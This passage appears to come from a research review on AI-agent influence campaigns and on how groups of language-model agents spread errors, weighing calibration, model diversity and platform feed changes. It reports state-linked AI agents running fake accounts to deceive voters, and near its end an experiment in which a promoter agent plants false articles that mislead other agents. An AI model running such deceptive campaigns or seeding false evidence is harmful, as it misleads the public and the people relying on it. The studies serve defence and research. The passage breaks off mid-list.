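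The base-rate problem also affects attempts to measure how common AI-written text is. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran a detector on about 2.4 million posts. The share it attributed to AI rose from 1.8% in January 2022 to 37% in October 2024 on the blogging site Medium, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. ChatGPT didn't exist in January 2022, so most of the posts flagged that month were probably false positives. False positives at the same rate could account for about half of Reddit's October 2024 figure. The rise on Medium is far too large for a constant error rate to explain, although people's own writing may also have changed.

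Even a perfect count of AI-written posts wouldn't show how many AI agents there are, because a person might use a model to polish a post, and an agent might reshare posts without writing any.

The share of bots also depends on whether researchers count accounts, posts or views. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks their makers were probably storing them for later use. They would greatly increase a count of fake accounts but add almost nothing to a count of reshares.

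Companies that sell monitoring services publish their own figures, usually without error rates. One of them, Two Six Technologies, found no major increase between 2024 and 2026 in fake accounts on X linked to China or Russia. It counted between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the number of posts from these accounts fell by half. It also judged that operators weren't widely using AI agents to create accounts and were reusing old ones instead. These figures cover only the accounts the company could find and attribute, but they are evidence against the idea that cheap AI has already greatly increased the number of state-run accounts on X, unless the new ones are much harder to find.

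### The autonomous campaigns of 2026

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, September 2026) reports that operators used freely available Chinese models to run hundreds of AI agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages. US officials and security researchers described the campaigns as crude. They attributed two to the Chinese and Iranian states and traced two others to private companies in Israel.

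The best-documented campaign is the Iranian one. Frenkel and colleagues write that its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, shared memes attacking the Republican Party, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Three weeks earlier, Meta had announced the removal of what appears to be the same network. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported that the network had only 31 Instagram accounts and four Facebook accounts, and that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of its meme accounts on Instagram. Meta called its reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited". The operators asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate with them, without success.

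The two descriptions differ on how much the AI did. The officials who spoke to the Times described agents that handled every stage of a campaign. Meta told Axios that people running the network had used AI to create some of its content, including memes. In its August report, Meta also said it had not yet seen attackers use agents "extensively at scale", although it expected this to change. Both descriptions could be accurate if the agents were also active on platforms that Meta doesn't own. But the evidence that agents ran the Iranian campaign on their own comes from officials the Times didn't name, and outsiders can't check it.

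The Times had reported that agents run by IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, used thousands of accounts to comment on Israel's coming election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. According to the Jerusalem Post, IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek replied that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse weakly protected models. He said the company bought 10,000 existing accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and gave them to agents running on a DeepSeek model. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement but, he said, weren't very successful. Sellek had an obvious reason to play down the effect, though posting on both sides of the election does look more like a test than an attempt to help one side.

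A network with more accounts can have fewer followers. In late 2025, Meta removed another Iran-linked network of about 300 accounts and pages. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that its Instagram personas had about 41,000 followers and got minimal engagement from real users. The network that Meta removed in 2026 had about a ninth as many accounts but nearly twice as many followers. Follower counts are also a poor measure of influence, because some followers may be fake and many real ones will never see a given post.

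Two operations that used ChatGPT suggest that attention may depend more on who carries a claim. OpenAI described them in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Operators in Russia ran a front research centre in Latin America and forged documents that they passed off as leaks, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. Operators in Iran invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments in bulk, which seem to have drawn little attention.

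### Swarms, and the problem of getting noticed

Twenty-two researchers had warned of campaigns like these before the Times reported them. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026), defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue common goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. The campaigns of 2026 meet part of this definition, but public reports contain little information about whether the agents remembered past exchanges or adapted to what worked.

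They worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to believe, so a swarm of a thousand apparently separate accounts could shift opinion even if each one is unpersuasive. If one operator runs the swarm, it represents at most one independent judgement. People who mistake it for a crowd may reshare its claims, adding human reshares to the automated ones.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that earlier campaigns achieved little of this. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a large operation on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could remove.

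How much AI would help depends on whether older campaigns were held back by having too few posts or by having posts that few accounts reshared. Suppose a campaign publishes 1,000 posts with a reproduction number of 0.1, meaning each share leads to an average of 0.1 more. The posts get about 1,110 shares, including the originals. If AI lets the operator publish ten times as many equally dull posts, the total rises to about 11,100, but 10,000 of those are the operator's own. If AI instead makes the original 1,000 posts good enough to raise the reproduction number to 0.9, the total is 10,000, and 9,000 of those come from other accounts. Being able to write more posts solves the first problem, but the campaigns of 2026 mostly seem to have had the second.

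Agents that test many versions of a message and keep the ones people respond to could, in principle, raise the reproduction number. The evidence from older bots is least informative about this part of the warning. A swarm could also matter without being widely seen. If people in a small community share a claim only after they have seen it from two or three sources, a few coordinated accounts can supply all of those sources at once, and the campaign would look negligible in a platform's totals.

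The evidence of low reach also comes almost entirely from detected campaigns. Meta removed the 300-account network before it had gained a large following, so nobody knows how far it would have spread. Undetected campaigns could be more effective than the known ones, or they could have gone unnoticed because hardly anyone saw them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

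Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank posts and what they reward. They also expect suspicion itself to cause harm, since people who believe that bots are everywhere may dismiss real opponents as fake. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would seem to confirm that belief even on a platform with 100 million human users and no bots, because it would flag five million people.

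## Does it help more to use different models or to calibrate each agent?

Agents that make the same mistakes are poor at catching one another's errors. An operator could run its agents on different models, or keep them all on one model and try to improve each agent's judgment. The second approach is often called calibration, but people use that word for at least three things.

### Three things called calibration

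Calibration usually means that an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated agent can still know almost nothing. For example, if half of all posts are true, an agent that gives every post a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated.

Calibration can also mean a sound rule for when to share. Suppose sharing a false post does three times as much harm as sharing a true one does good. An agent should share only posts it thinks are more than 75% likely to be true. If its instructions reward engagement, it may share posts it thinks are 30% likely to be true, even if that estimate is accurate.

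Finally, calibration can mean discounting peers who are not independent. The opposite mistake, correlation neglect, is to treat agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, this costs nothing when the sources really are independent. How much to discount depends on the correlation. Suppose a post is equally likely to be true or false, and three agents that are each right 65% of the time all judge it true:

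| Error correlation between the agents | Chance that the post is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% |

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested a common remedy, telling a model to count each source only once. They gave four models six reports, three from each of two sources, and stated how reliable and how correlated the reports were. When reports from the same source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases. This made their answers worse, raising the average squared distance from the correct probability by 0.044. The instruction would increase a perfect reasoner's error by almost exactly the same amount, so both models must have been combining the evidence nearly perfectly without it.

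For Claude Haiku 5.5, the same instruction raised the error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by 0.030 when they were copies. A blanket instruction to distrust agreement can therefore make an agent less accurate if it was already weighing the evidence well. On a social network, nobody tells an agent how correlated its peers are, so even a perfect reasoner would have to estimate the correlation.

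### A case where both help equally

Suppose that N agents each estimate the probability that a post is true, and a platform averages their estimates. The expected squared error of the average is

b² + v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Here b is the shared bias, meaning the amount by which the agents overestimate or underestimate on average. The variance v measures how much one agent's error varies around that bias from post to post, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors. With a bias of 0.1, a variance of 0.04, a correlation of 0.5 and 1,000 agents, the error has two parts:

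| | From shared bias | From varying errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Bias removed | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Correlation halved | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Removing the bias and halving the correlation help equally here. In a large group, removing the bias reduces the squared error by b², and halving the correlation reduces it by vρ/2. If the bias were 0.2, removing it would help four times as much as halving the correlation. If it were 0.05, removing it would help only a quarter as much. A bias of about 0.1 is realistic, since the three models in Spiro's forecasting study overestimated the chance of a Yes by 7 to 14 percentage points. Adding agents barely helps, because going from 1,000 to a million would reduce the squared error by only 0.00002.

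An operator needs past cases with known outcomes to remove the bias. The correction subtracts a constant, so it fixes only errors that go the same way every time. If a model rates some kinds of post too high and others too low, the errors can cancel out in b, but every copy of the model still makes them. They then count towards v and ρ, and remain after the correction.

Errors shared by all copies of a model can make up most of the total error. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked teams of up to 30 copies of a model to estimate quantities to within an order of magnitude. About 87% of the squared error came from the model's average answer to each question being wrong, and the rest came from variation between copies. Averaging the copies' estimates therefore reduced the typical error by only about 6%. Some of the reference answers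 were implausible, which makes the shared error look larger than it is, since every model will seem wrong in the same way.

Adding a different model can cancel some of these errors, but that model may also be less accurate. Suppose a large group is split equally between models A and B. Leaving out the constant bias, the squared error of the group's average is (A + B + 2C)/4, where A and B are the squared errors that would remain in a group using only that model, and C is the covariance between the two models' errors. If A is 0.02 and C is 0.01, the mixed group is more accurate than one using only model A as long as B is below 0.04, which is twice A.

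### More diversity, less error?

People often cite a theorem of the social scientist Scott Page as proof that diverse groups do better. The diversity prediction theorem holds for any set of estimates of one quantity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose the true value is 50 and two agents estimate 40 and 70. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The estimates average 55 and each is 15 away from it, so their variance is 225. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 25, the squared error of the average estimate.

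Under the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of a group's average equals the agents' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. This is an identity, so it can't be used to predict what will happen when an operator adds diversity. Suppose the true value is 50 and two agents estimate 40 and 70. If the second agent changes its estimate to 90, the variance rises from 225 to 625, but the average squared error rises from 250 to 850, so the squared error of the group's average rises from 25 to 225.

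The theorem guarantees that the average estimate is at least as good as the average agent, but not that it is better than the best agent. With estimates of 40 and 70, the average is better than both agents, but with 40 and 90 it is worse than the first agent. The theorem also applies only to averages of numbers, so it doesn't cover agents that decide in turn.

### Perfect agents still cascade

The agents in the 1992 model are calibrated in all three senses, since they also ignore shares that merely follow a cascade. They still enter a wrong cascade 25% of the time when private signals are right 70% of the time.

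Discounting doesn't change how often such a crowd goes wrong. Whether agents discount earlier shares or treat each one as an independent signal, Carol would share after two shares, and so would everyone after her. The two crowds differ only in how sure they are, and so in how readily a fact-check can change their minds.

Using different models wouldn't prevent these cascades either. The 1992 agents already have independent signals, the most that different models could provide. They still go wrong as a group because they see only whether others shared, which reveals little of what those others know. Different models and better calibration are therefore more useful where agents judge a post separately, or where they can see more of one another's reasons or confidence.

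### Can an agent tell when to stand firm?

When an agent's peers disagree with it, changing its answer may correct a mistake or introduce one. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, showed that blocking only the harmful changes is exactly as hard as knowing whether the first answer was right. A change is harmful when the agent abandons a right answer. Among the answers that an agent changes, then, the harmful changes are simply those where it was right to begin with. Any score that picks out harmful changes must also pick out right first answers. (Hu's definition counts any change away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong.)

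Such a filter's accuracy depends on how well signals from a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Hu measured this with the AUROC, the same area under the curve used in Botometer's tests, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across six families of open models, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 using whichever signal worked best. The signals included the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to each answer and its internal activations.

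Several attempts to do better failed. Combining signals didn't help on average, and the reasons one model wrote for its changes identified the harmful ones no better than chance. Hu also altered models' activations along the direction that seemed to represent being correct. Moderate alterations changed how often a model revised its answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. Larger versions of one model did better up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear gain from there to 72 billion.

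A filter with an AUROC below 1 can still be useful. The table shows what the filters could do under the simple statistical assumptions in Hu's simulations. The last column covers groups where at least four-fifths of agents start out wrong.

| AUROC of the filter | Harmful changes blocked | Beneficial changes blocked | Groups that settle on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 100% |
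| 0.64 | 60% | 40% | 98% |
| 0.89 | 81% | 19% | 41% |
| 0.96 | 89% | 11% | 5% or less |

Hu concludes that filters within the measured range leave the problem largely intact. That is fair at the bottom of the range, but a filter at the top would save more than half of these groups. However, agents may well be worse at judging whether they are right on the hard questions that most of them get wrong, which is where a group needs the filter most. The result also applies only to what an agent can do with the information it already has. An agent that looks up a source can get better at telling whether it was right.

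### The tipping point

Hu also worked out how many agents must start out right for a group to reach the right answer. Let p be the fraction that start out right. Of the agents that are wrong, let μ be the fraction that favour the most popular wrong answer, and let r be the average confidence of wrong agents divided by that of right ones. If agents move towards the answer with the most confidence behind it, the right answer has a weight of p and its main rival has a weight of μr(1 − p). The two are equal at

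p* = μr / (1 + μr)

The group moves towards the truth above p* and towards the popular mistake below it. If μ is 0.6 and r is 1, p* is 0.375. Halving either μ or r lowers p* to 0.23, because p* depends only on their product. In this formula, making wrong agents disagree with one another helps as much as making them less confident.

The two may not be equally achievable. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so at least a third of the wrong agents must favour the most popular of these. Diversity alone therefore cannot lower p* below 0.25. Hu's measurements gave an average μ of 0.61 and an average r of 0.95, which put p* at about 0.37. Hu estimates that it would have been about 0.32 with well-calibrated agents.

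Hu tested groups of 6 to 24 agents on multiple-choice questions. Groups that started mostly right nearly always stayed right, and groups that started mostly wrong usually settled on a wrong answer. The crossover was near the predicted p*. Adding more agents did not help. A correct minority lost at least 71% of the time, although few questions suited that test.

Showing agents how confident their peers were made no difference. Wrong agents were nearly as confident as right ones, so the others could learn little from their confidence. The formula also predicts almost no effect, since hiding confidence would in effect set r to 1, which would raise p* only from 0.37 to 0.38. The result is weak evidence against calibration because the experiment doesn't show what would happen if confidence were informative.

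### When confidence carries information

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. Five copies of a small model answered a question, saw one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds. In some versions, the researchers drew ten first answers and kept five that were as varied as possible. In theory, ordinary debate leaves the average chance of a right answer unchanged, because agents are as likely to be pulled away from the truth as towards it. Varied first answers make it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, and agents then give that answer more weight if stated confidence tracks correctness.

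The table averages the accuracy that Zhu and colleagues report across six sets of questions:

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Training agents to give accurate confidence looks slightly better than varying their first answers, but that training also rewarded right answers. Zhu and colleagues ran a control in which agents with varied first answers learned to pick the best answer without a reward for accurate confidence. Compared with that control, the confidence reward added about 2 percentage points for Qwen and 1 for Llama. Varied first answers alone improved on ordinary debate by 4.6 points for Qwen and 2.8 for Llama. Much of this gain only made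 up for the harm done by ordinary debate, since a plain vote did nearly as well.

The variety here came from one model giving different answers. An operator can therefore get some of the benefit of diversity without a second model, as long as the model sometimes produces the right answer.

### Better than the best, or better than average?

Several experiments have tested groups that mix models, but they use different baselines. Hu compared mixed groups with their best member, and the mixed groups did worse in all three runs on each of two tests. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, the mixed groups were right 60% to 66% of the time and their best member 71% to 77%. On a set of science questions, the mixed groups were right 80% to 87% of the time and their best member 86% to 90%.

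This applies to operators who know which model is best, and they should use that model. Operators who don't know need a comparison between mixed groups and the average of the single-model groups, which Hu doesn't report.

Fortuna and Bertalanič compared mixed teams with both their average member and their best. On questions in mathematics, general knowledge and science, mixed teams clearly beat their average member but not their strongest. On order-of-magnitude estimates, a team of five models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, beat all its members. Mixing models therefore seems a good choice when an operator can't tell which model is best, and sometimes even when the best model is known.

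The contrast between the tasks makes sense because estimates that are too high and too low partly cancel when averaged, but a vote can't turn two different wrong answers into a right one. Fortuna and Bertalanič also proved a limit on voting for large groups of identical agents facing a two-way choice. If each agent is right a fraction p of the time and ρ is the correlation between them, a vote can change accuracy by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). When p is 0.7, the limit is 21 percentage points at a correlation of 0.5 and about 4 at a correlation of 0.9.

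Hu's most encouraging result for diversity was that agents made about 2.2 times as many harmful changes after seeing a panel of peers that all gave the same wrong answer as they did after seeing a mixed panel. However, the experimenter constructed these panels, so the result doesn't show that using different models would produce disagreement. Different models that share a misconception will still give the same wrong answer.

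### Different parts of the same flag

The clearest success for teams that mix models comes from *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026). Each agent sees only a small piece of a country's flag, tries to identify the flag, and then exchanges guesses with other agents. When eight agents could all see one another's guesses, teams combining GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams using either model alone.

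The two models were about equally accurate when they worked alone, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually matched the piece of flag it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country whose flag couldn't contain that piece. When its own piece was ambiguous, GPT-5.4 was also more likely than GPT-4o to look for a third country that fitted the evidence, instead of copying the country others had named. Pavlova and Tanaka think the mixed teams benefited from these differences. Hu's mixed groups, by contrast, had one member that was clearly the strongest, and the others could make it less accurate.

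How much weight agents gave to one another also mattered. Pavlova and Tanaka varied one line of the prompt, from telling agents to rely mostly on their own evidence to telling them to update readily towards others' guesses. The average share of agents that ended with the right country rose from 54% to 81%. When agents met in pairs instead, accuracy peaked before the instruction to update was at its strongest, because agents began to rely too much on partners who were wrong. How much weight agents should give to others therefore depends on how they communicate, and probably also on what evidence they hold, since peers' guesses are more useful when those peers have seen different evidence.

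Different evidence helped even when agents used the same model. In one game, agents running on GPT-4o each saw a piece of a flag and met in pairs to work out which country it belonged to. Groups of four agreed on the wrong country in roughly 30% of games. Groups of 128 never did, because at least one agent nearly always had a piece that ruled the wrong country out. But most of the large groups ended up split between the right country and a plausible alternative, and average accuracy was highest with 16 agents. Agents that all read the same post don't have this variety of evidence unless they look for it elsewhere.

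### Personalities and specialists

Giving agents different personalities is an easier way to vary them than using different models. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of a social network. Each simulation used a single model, and nearly all had 100 agents. The agents' prompts described personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. In the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, societies with more varied personalities held more varied opinions but were less divided into separate camps. When personalities were nearly uniform, only about 4% of replies went to someone on the opposite side of an issue, compared with about 17% in the baseline society.

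Societies with more varied personalities also had more accurate average estimates of real-world quantities, though the most varied were no more accurate than the baseline. Bin Tareaf warns that this link is partly arithmetic. By the diversity prediction theorem, more varied estimates have a more accurate average if individual accuracy stays the same. Discussion had very little effect, and agents' private estimates barely changed. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, varied personalities were not linked to varied opinions, so an operator can't assume that personality prompts will produce disagreement.

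Agents in these societies were also bad at pooling what they knew. In one task, facts known to everyone favoured the weaker of two candidates, while the facts that favoured the better one were scattered among the agents. Only about 12% of agents chose the better candidate after discussion.

In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) compared giving agents role labels with giving them different models. They ran 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents judged statements about medicines, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma", and then saw how many of their neighbours agreed. In some runs, every agent used the same general model, with or without labels such as "mathematician". In others, agents used a mixture of that model and 14 versions of Llama 3 further trained in fields such as medicine and chemistry.

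With one model and random labels, all 48 agents gave the same first answer in 65% of runs. When the agents used specialist models, an average of 70% gave the most common first answer. That share rose by 17 to 19 percentage points after ten rounds, so discussion removed much of the initial disagreement. Labels had no statistically significant effect on how much agreement changed, but groups that began in complete agreement could not agree more. Matching the labels to the models' specialities made no detectable difference either.

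Different models therefore look more promising than different labels for getting independent first judgements. But Savcisens and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, so their results don't show whether the extra disagreement made the groups right more often.

### From answers to reshares

None of these experiments measured resharing. Most of them tested answering questions (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, and Fortuna and Bertalanič), identifying a picture (the Flag Game) or judging medical claims (Savcisens and colleagues). Bin Tareaf's agents had a news feed and could post, reply and like, but they could not reshare.

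When agents can only share or not share, there is just one way to be wrong, so μ in Hu's formula is always 1 and the tipping point p* is r/(1 + r). Using different models can't lower this tipping point. It can only make it less likely that most agents start out wrong. Better calibration could lower it from 0.5 to 0.33 if it made wrong agents half as confident as right ones, but only if agents could see one another's confidence, which a count of reshares doesn't show.

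Using a few different models could even let more posts take off. In an earlier example, every agent reshared the same favoured tenth of posts with probability 0.13 and the rest with probability 0.03, and each reshare reached 20 new agents. Now suppose the population is split equally among several models, each with its own favoured tenth, chosen independently:

| Number of models | Posts that take off |
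|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 3% |

With two models, each agent that sees a post favoured by either model has an average chance of 0.08 of resharing it. The post's R is therefore 1.6, so it can still spread, and nearly twice as many posts are now favoured by at least one model. Using different models starts to help only when a post favoured by just one of them can no longer spread, which happens here at five models.

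Removing the bias from every agent would work even if they all ran the same model. If each agent reshared each post with probability 0.04, R would be 0.8 and no post would spread widely. But an operator would first have to find out which posts the model favours. Mixing models doesn't require that knowledge, but it works only if the models favour different posts. No study has yet compared what different models choose to reshare.

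## Which changes to platforms and agents reduce harmful cascades?

An operator can change only its own agents, while the platform decides what every agent sees and in what order, and how many accounts one person may run.

### Hiding the score

In the 1992 model, a cascade can form only if agents see earlier choices, so the most direct remedy is to hide those choices for a while. If a platform hides all votes on a post until 21 independent agents have voted, each right 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong only about 2.6% of the time. The delay matters little when agents vote within seconds, but hiding votes can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

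Hiding counts permanently may also lead agents to reshare more. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a network of 500 GPT-4o-mini agents that could post, reshare and follow, with personas from a survey of American voters. Each feed had ten posts, five from accounts the agent followed and five from other accounts, chosen mainly for their popularity. When the researchers hid reshare and follower counts, average reshares per post rose from 1.1 to 1.4. Agents had been using follower counts to judge which accounts mattered, and they became less selective without them.

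Popularity still influenced those agents because the feed still favoured popular posts. A platform that hides a score but sorts by it removes only part of the signal. In the recreated Music Lab experiment, for example, six of the seven models in the earlier table moved further from independent choices when the songs were ranked.

The order of posts in a feed can strongly affect which ones agents react to. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 agents, also running on GPT-4o-mini, feeds of 40 real posts. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of likes, comments, reshares and follows went to the first three posts. With two news posts added at random positions, agents reacted to news 0.23 times per feed. Adding four raised this to 0.36, but putting two in first and third place raised it to 1.62.

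Li and colleagues treat the size of this effect with caution because they wanted to predict how people would behave, and people scroll through a feed while a model takes it in as one long text. On a platform for agents, though, the effect may reflect how the users really behave. It won't hold for every model, since most of those in the Music Lab experiment chose fairly evenly from a list of 48 songs. Shuffling the feed differently for each agent would at least stop one post from being at the top for everyone.

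### Reordering the feed

Larooij and Törnberg also tried five other changes. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Change | Reshares of the top post | Reshares per post | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 1.1 | – |
| Newest posts first | 57 | 1.1 | Partisan accounts gained influence |
| Less-reshared posts favoured | 121 | 1.2 | No clear effect on partisanship |
| Opposing views favoured | 181 | 1.1 | Little change |
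| Empathetic and reasoned posts favoured | 180 | 1.1 | Partisan accounts lost influence, but attention became slightly more unequal |
| Counts hidden | 169 | 1.4 | More following |
| Biographies hidden | 200 | 1.0 | Little change |

In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, showing the newest posts first cut the largest cascade by three-quarters. Agents reshared about as often as before but spread their reshares over more posts. Whether that is an improvement depends on which posts lost attention, and the simulation didn't measure whether posts were true. Larooij and Törnberg regard the effects as upper limits because they made each change more drastic than a commercial platform probably would.

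The evidence is also weak because all five runs used the same model, so the differences between them reflect chance and don't show how much results would vary with other models. If GPT-4o-mini tends to favour extreme posts, a feed without popularity ranking could help those posts in every run, while another model might ignore them. The researchers repeated the unmodified simulation with a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 and found the same general patterns, but they tested the six changes only on GPT-4o-mini. In the naming games, groups running on different models often favoured opposite words, so a feed change that works with one model could backfire with another.

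### When most agents read the same few accounts

Even a population with independent errors can lose most of its information if a few accounts dominate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, worked out how much. In their model, each agent starts with its own estimate of some number and repeatedly moves it towards the estimates of agents it pays attention to. The group's final average is then a weighted average of the first estimates. If agent i's first estimate has weight qᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the effective number of judgements is

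1 / Σ qᵢ²

With 100 agents and equal weights, this is 100. If one agent has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is about four.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent may use only part of what it could read. Liu and colleagues give each of an agent's sources a score, s, which is the agent's exposure to the source multiplied by the source's standing in the network. Standing is higher for accounts that prominent accounts read. The share of attention that goes to source j is

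sⱼ^(1/β) / Σ sₖ^(1/β)

where β is the attention width. An agent with three sources would divide its attention like this:

| Attention width β | Source with score 0.5 | Source with score 0.3 | Source with score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 33% | 32% |

Suppose one account is every other agent's favourite source, and that account has a favourite of its own. As agents focus more on their favourites, nearly all the weight moves to these two accounts, and the effective number of judgements falls to two. Liu and colleagues proved that if every agent gives at least half its attention to its favourite, this number cannot exceed eight, whether there are a hundred agents or ten million.

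Widening attention helps, but it may not restore the full number. With very wide attention, an agent weighs all its contacts equally. If connections are mutual, an agent's influence is then proportional to its number of contacts, d, and the effective number is

(Σd)² / Σd²

The effective number equals the size of the population only when every agent has the same number of contacts. If half of 1,000 agents have two contacts and the other half have twelve, it is 662. The formula doesn't cover one-way following, where the effective number can be much lower. If 1,000 agents all read the same ten accounts, and those ten read only one another, the effective number in the long run is at most ten, however evenly the agents spread their attention.

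### A price on attention

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to give each source a divisor that starts at 1. Before allocating an agent's attention, the system divides each source's weight by its divisor. After every round, it multiplies the divisor by the total attention the source received, scaled so that the average source receives 1.

Suppose each of ten agents gives 80% of its attention to the same account and splits the rest equally among the other nine. The popular account receives 8 units, so its price rises to 8, while the other prices fall to 0.22. In the next round, every account gets 10% of each agent's attention. One update is enough because all the agents divide their attention in the same way. On a more varied network, the system has to repeat the update, and it will eventually even out the attention if connections are mutual and every agent gives some weight to its own view.

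Once every source receives exactly 1 unit, the effective number equals the size of the population. But agents that ignored one another would also achieve this, because the average of their first estimates gives everyone's information equal weight. The theorem therefore shows only that pricing stops discussion from making the group's average worse.

The tests with language models are more informative, because the agents had to combine what they knew. In HiddenBench, each agent holds different clues to a problem. In Werewolf, villagers hold alibis that together identify a hidden werewolf. Liu and colleagues put a misleading agent in the most influential position and measured how often the group found the right answer:

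| Test | Narrow attention | Wide attention | Narrow, with pricing | Narrow, nobody misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, 8 agents, Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| HiddenBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 27% | 38% | 55% |
| Werewolf, 6 agents, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 87% | 55% | 71% |
| Werewolf, 16 agents, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 59% | 24% | 16% |

With narrow attention, the misleading agent nearly always prevailed. Pricing helped in each of these cases, but much less in the larger Werewolf game, where a group with narrow attention did badly even when the werewolf did not mislead it. Llama did better with pricing than with wide attention, perhaps because it handled long prompts poorly. Pricing can do harm when attention is already wide, as in the first HiddenBench test, where it lowered accuracy from 73% to 60%. In an ordinary debate, where agents didn't depend on one another's clues, neither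 pricing nor wider attention made much difference.

In these tests, a separate program controlled each agent's attention by choosing which messages to put in its prompt. It added the most influential sources first and stopped once it had covered 90% of the influence. The results therefore show what can happen when a feed withholds most of what others have written, as any ranked feed does, but not how narrow an agent's own attention is.

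Pricing would face further problems on a real platform. It holds back a careful fact-checker as much as any other popular account. Liu and colleagues describe a version that gives accurate sources more weight, but it requires knowing which sources are accurate. Pricing also can't remove shared errors, which limit the effective number of judgements however evenly agents spread their attention. Because each account has its own price, a person with 100 accounts would get 100 shares of attention.

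### Checking a claim when the evidence is false

Telling agents to check claims before sharing them helps only if the evidence they find is better than the crowd's opinion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of that evidence is planted, in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They invented 540 false claims, such as that a real pop group had gained a member who doesn't exist. In each trial, one agent promoted a claim through messages and articles on a simulated web. Five other agents, which weren't told to favour the claim, exchanged messages, kept memories and searched that web for ten rounds. An agent that accepted the claim published a supporting article, which the others could then find.

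When the researchers simply asked the ten models about the claims, none accepted more than about 9% of them. After ten rounds, average acceptance was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B.

Search misled the agents more than discussion did. Agents running on Qwen3-8B accepted 85% of the false claims when they could only search and 27.5% when they could only talk. In a test with no discussion, agents accepted 88% of the claims when just one of ten search results was a false article. However, the claims were about things that don't exist, so the genuine pages contained nothing about them. Search should work better against false claims about well-documented subjects.

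The promoter's model may matter too. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 accepted 10% of a sample of 100 claims when the promoter ran on Qwen3-8B, and 47% of the full set when the promoter also ran on Opus 5. Opus 5 may write more convincing articles, or agents may find text from their own model easier to believe.

Banning the promoter came too late. When it stopped halfway through, acceptance five rounds later was within one percentage point of its earlier level, because the articles and memories remained. Yu and colleagues then compared four defences, using Qwen3-8B:

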